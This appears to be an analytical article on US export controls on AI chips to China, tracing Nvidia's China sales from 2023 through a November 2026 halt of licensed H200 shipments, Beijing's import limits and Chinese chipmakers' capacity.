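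Chinese customers might also stay away from American chips that are better than their own, because Washington could cut off the supply again. The CSIS researchers concluded that there was "no way back" to the earlier trade in chips, partly because China had changed its view of the United States as a supplier. Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026) states this most strongly: the Chinese authorities no longer consider American chip companies reliable, and American companies have no prospect of regaining their old position. (Brookings disclosed that Google, which designs its own AI chips, is one of its donors.)

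Brookings compared AI chips with payment cards. In the early 2000s, China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments, although their networks were better than China UnionPay's. China lost a trade case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic transaction there until 2024, and by then UnionPay had caught up. A temporary exclusion can therefore cause a lasting loss of position, but in this case China imposed the exclusion, not the United States. If Beijing would have treated AI chips the same way, or if Washington had already lost Beijing's trust in 2019 and 2022, then a pause in export controls in 2023 would have preserved little more than some years of sales.

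### Competition abroad

For US industry to lose its lead, Chinese companies would also have to succeed outside China. Varas and Varadarajan offered telecommunications equipment as a precedent. Lucent, Nortel and Motorola led that industry in 2000. Their combined revenue fell by 45% in five years, and their research spending fell by almost as much because they kept it at 12% of revenue. Chinese companies entered with cheaper equipment and held 38% of the world market by 2018. European competitors eventually took over the three North American companies.

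The initial shock, however, was the crash after the dot-com bubble, not the loss of China. The precedent shows what can happen to companies that lose a large part of their revenue, but Nvidia was not about to do so in 2023, when it had more orders than it could fill.

The forecast that Varas and Varadarajan drew from other industries is also weak. They suggested that Chinese companies might eventually win 35% to 55% of the world chip market, assuming that China's share of supply would reach 1.5 to 2.5 times its share of demand. Of the five industries they examined, only telecommunications equipment and solar panels had reached that range. The ratio was 1.4 for smartphones, 1.0 for flat-panel displays and 0.9 for LEDs. China accounted for 23% of world chip demand, so these lower ratios would give its companies about 21% to 32% of the market.

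American chip sales to China could hurt other American companies. McGuire argued that Chinese cloud providers were building few large data centers abroad because they lacked chips. If Nvidia sold them enough, they could compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for foreign customers. So a sale that helps Nvidia does not always help US industry, although Kress spoke as if it did.

### What the government wanted in return

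On July 26, 2023, nine days after meeting the chief executives, Commerce Secretary Raimondo said the rules "will deny some revenue to American companies, but we think it's worth it" (Shepardson, 2023, *US commerce chief says China export controls will hit companies' revenue*). She said that China wanted the most sophisticated American technology to advance its military and that the administration would not allow it.

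According to this reply, the US gives up revenue in exchange for security, so even a permanent loss would not prove the controls wrong. Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman reach a similar conclusion in a theoretical model, cited by Crosignani and colleagues, in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could leave the country that imposes them better off.

The benefit of the controls is hard to measure. On the day of Kress's first warning, Mendoza (2023) noted in *Insights*, a round-up for the news site Semafor, that experts could only theorize about how China's military would use AI. Later defenders of the controls therefore counted computing power, which companies need to develop and run AI models. McGuire considered it the one clear American advantage in AI. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated that the United States would gain 31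 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips there and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip for China, it would gain less than four times as much.

As a compromise, Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that a trickle of exports might raise Nvidia's share of the Chinese market without giving up the overall American lead. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that controls in general have rarely kept a technology from spreading in the long run, and that continued investment in research has been a better way to stay ahead.

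In July 2023, Raimondo said controls should not be so broad that American companies lose revenue while China gets the same product elsewhere. By that standard, the case for barring Nvidia's chips was strong in 2023, when China had no equal substitute, but it would weaken as Chinese chips improved. Kress's warning also depended on that improvement. If Chinese companies could soon make competitive chips, Nvidia would lose the market and the controls would stop working. Otherwise, the controls would work and Chinese customers would still want Nvidia's chips. Beijing could also make its companies buy Chinese chips before those were good or plentiful enough, and then American companies would lose the market while China remained short of computing power.

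## What happened to Nvidia's sales in China after the rule

Nvidia's sales in China fell almost as soon as the October 2023 rule took effect. In February 2024 Kress told investors that China had accounted for a mid-single-digit percentage of data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in January. That revenue totaled $18.4 billion, so China's share was probably around $0.9 billion, less than half of what it had been the previous summer. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, but US rules barred Nvidia from shipping its best ones without a license, and it was only beginning to offer chips designed to fit the new limits.

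### The H20 sells, and Washington stops it

Sales recovered during 2024 as Nvidia began delivering the H20, which stayed just under the rule's limits and so needed no license. Customers billed in China spent $3.7 billion with Nvidia in the quarter that ended in July 2024, according to Fortune (2025). That figure includes gaming chips and leaves out Chinese companies billed elsewhere, so it is only a rough guide to data-center sales. In August 2024, Kress said data-center sales in China were growing, but that the country's share of data-center revenue was still below its level before the controls.

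In the quarter ended April 27, 2025, the H20 alone brought in $4.6 billion. This was about twice what China had spent per quarter on all of Nvidia's data-center products in mid-2023, though it was only 12% of data-center revenue because sales elsewhere had grown faster. Chinese customers who could no longer buy the H800 had evidently bought the much weaker H20 instead.

Nvidia made those sales before April 9, when the US government told the company that it needed a license for the H20. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, neither of which the 2023 rule had limited. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy. Kress had said in 2023 that strong demand elsewhere would cushion a ban, but that demand did little to reduce this loss. Nvidia could give factory capacity to other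 customers, but few buyers outside China wanted the H20, which it had built for China with most of the computing power removed.

The Trump administration reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Huang had met the president shortly before. In August the government began to issue licenses, and officials expected to receive 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales. Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

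Kress left H20 sales to China out of her forecast for the next quarter, but she said they could reach $5 billion if geopolitical issues receded. As in 2023, she presented Nvidia's sales as being in the national interest. Fortune quoted her as saying, "Every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy."

### Beijing discourages purchases

The main obstacle was now the Chinese government. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Huang said in October that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero. He was referring to new sales of advanced chips, since Chinese data centers still had many of Nvidia's older ones. He was also lobbying Washington at the time.

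In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on November 19, Kress said H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million, 1% of the amount she had thought possible in August. She said that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and an increasingly competitive market in China.

She did not say how much each of these two factors contributed. The second would mean that Chinese chips had become good enough to win customers from the H20, as the companies had warned in 2023. But the sales figures cannot show whether this happened, because buyers would have stopped ordering from Nvidia whether they chose Huawei chips on merit or followed official advice.

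Kress also blamed American policy. She said she was disappointed that Nvidia could not ship "more competitive" data-center products to China, and that America had to win the support of every developer, including those in China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had made a similar argument about rival software ecosystems in 2023. Her remarks also implied that the H20 had become too weak to sell and that Nvidia needed permission to sell something better.

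### The H200 licenses

After a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the US government began reviewing license applications individually, subject to security conditions. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) credits months of lobbying by Huang for the permission.

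The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, so its total processing performance is about 15,800, more than three times the limit. In 2023, little more than two years before it licensed the H200, the US government had presumed it would deny licenses for the A800, a chip 4% over the limit. By the time the H200 was licensed, it was no longer Nvidia's best chip.

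The government also changed how it took its share, placing a 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the United States. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips were routed through the country so that the government could collect the money. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, would otherwise have had no reason to send them there. A tariff on imports also avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form.

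Huang was still making the case in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

Washington approved 10 Chinese companies as buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), which would allow a million in total. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The same week, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the number of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries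 remained negligible.

The chips were scarce in China because Beijing had set up its own import licensing system, under which it too decided case by case. In August Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips in recent weeks, a tenth of what the United States allowed them. Most of the rest had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports.

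Beijing was limiting purchases that Chinese companies wanted to make because it sought to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Letting in a few thousand chips at a time allowed the largest companies to meet their most urgent needs while Huawei lost few orders.

The first shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter that ended on July 26, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data-center computing products sold in China.

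### The halt of November 2026

Kress announced that quarter's results on November 17 as interim chief executive. Huang had resigned the week before, during an inquiry into whether a company called Megaspeed had helped divert Nvidia's chips to China. Kress was still chief financial officer, and Nvidia's trade compliance teams now reported directly to her, according to Estrada's *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (2026).

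Kress said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, H20 and H200. She then said, "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China", and added that the forecast included no such sales. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

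The statement about shipping mattered more than the forecast. Nvidia had left China out of its forecasts for more than a year, including the one for the quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion there. Total revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, $7.8 billion above the midpoint of the forecast, and sales in China accounted for almost a third of the difference.

The $2.4 billion fits the deliveries Reuters had reported. At roughly $30,000 per H200, it would buy 80,000 chips, or 10,000 for each of eight companies. But at the same price, the estimated stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, several times all the licensed H200 sales Nvidia had disclosed. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

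The table shows Nvidia's sales to China in billions of dollars. Nvidia has changed how it reports them, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Quarter ended | Data-center revenue | Sales to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30, 2023 | 10.3 | 2.1–2.6 (all data-center products) | 20–25% |
| January 28, 2024 | 18.4 | about 0.9 (all data-center products) | about 5% |
| April 27, 2025 | 39.1 | 4.6 (H20) | 12% |
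| October 26, 2025 | 51 | 0.05 (H20) | 0.1% |
| July 26, 2026 | 89 | under 0.9 (H200) | under 1% |
| October 25, 2026 | 107.6 | 2.4 (licensed Hopper products) | 2% |

Nvidia sold about as much in dollars to China in the autumn of 2026 as it had when Kress gave her warning. But its data-center revenue had grown more than tenfold, to a reported $107.6 billion, so sales to China were now 2% of it.

If China had kept its old share, it would have brought in $22 to $27 billion that quarter. Not all of the difference can be counted as lost sales, because Chinese companies might not have increased their spending as fast as American ones did, and Nvidia could not necessarily have made that many more chips. The figures do show that the business Kress wanted to protect in 2023 had become small enough for Nvidia to give up without much effect on its results.

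In 2023 Nvidia was selling China the H800, a version of its newest data-center chip. By October 2026 Nvidia had released two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but it could not sell data-center chips from either one to China.

### Who stopped the shipments

Nvidia halted the sales despite US approval, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). This time, neither government had publicly ordered a stop. Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, said that "national security dynamics" were causing major changes in the company's market.

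The timing suggests pressure from Washington. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that if Nvidia were a bank with such a compliance record, regulators would have removed many of its executives. On November 16, BIS had issued a remote-access rule requiring licenses in some cases when data centers abroad rent computing power to companies in China and other restricted places. On the day of the earnings call, the board announced a new committee to oversee export controls. A company in that position might well stop sales that were legal but unpopular.

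Another possible explanation is that Nvidia delivered all the chips Beijing would let in. Beijing had been admitting about 10,000 chips per company, and Nvidia's sales for the quarter work out to about that many for most of the approved buyers. Kress's words fit either explanation, and both could be true.

Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, blamed the United States. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), he told the state-run newspaper Global Times that Washington eases restrictions "for a while, then revokes the licenses". That fairly describes what happened to the H20 in April 2025, but no one has reported that the government revoked the H200 licenses. The distinction may not matter much to a Chinese buyer, since the supply stopped in both cases.

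Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on November 23, but this did not restart the shipments. News reports up to December 2 mentioned no resumption, and The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported no sign that the curbs were easing. Nvidia also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Cloud companies in those countries can rent computing power to Chinese customers.

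On December 1 Huang told Congress that national security "must set the boundaries", a more deferential position than he had taken in April. He also said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). A senior Democrat who questioned him said afterward that Huang had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips ended up in China (AFP, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*). Both statements could be true if other companies diverted the chips.

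American policy could loosen or tighten. The White House wants steady relations with Beijing, while Democrats, who will control the next Congress, are expected to seek stricter chip controls, according to analysts in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026).

### What Chinese chipmakers can supply

James thought in August that the H200 had come too late because Chinese chips had already cornered the market. Chinese chipmakers may have been winning most of the new orders that Beijing allowed, but they could still have been supplying far less than their customers needed.

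Figures for Huawei's output are uncertain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. If both that plan and Reuters' estimate are right, Beijing was holding up about as many H200s in Hong Kong as the number of 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026, and the H200 is the faster chip.

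Chinese chips have made more progress in inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. Chen Jing, vice president of a Chinese technology research institute, told Global Times that chips from Huawei's Ascend line and from Cambricon, another Chinese maker, can already do much of this work. In June 2026 a regional unit of China Mobile tested Huawei hardware on a live network for tasks with very long inputs. Such tasks depend on fast memory, so they suit the H200 well.

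Training is harder to move to other chips because, Chen said, it requires thousands or tens of thousands of chips to work together reliably for months, with software adapted to the new hardware. A state newspaper has little reason to play down Chinese technology, so his caution about training is more credible than his confidence about inference. He also thought Nvidia's advantage from CUDA would weaken once customers could run their models reliably on other chips.

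Chen estimated that the H20s and H200s already in China could support companies' current operations for another six to 12 months. He expected the companies to struggle more when they needed larger clusters to train their next flagship models.
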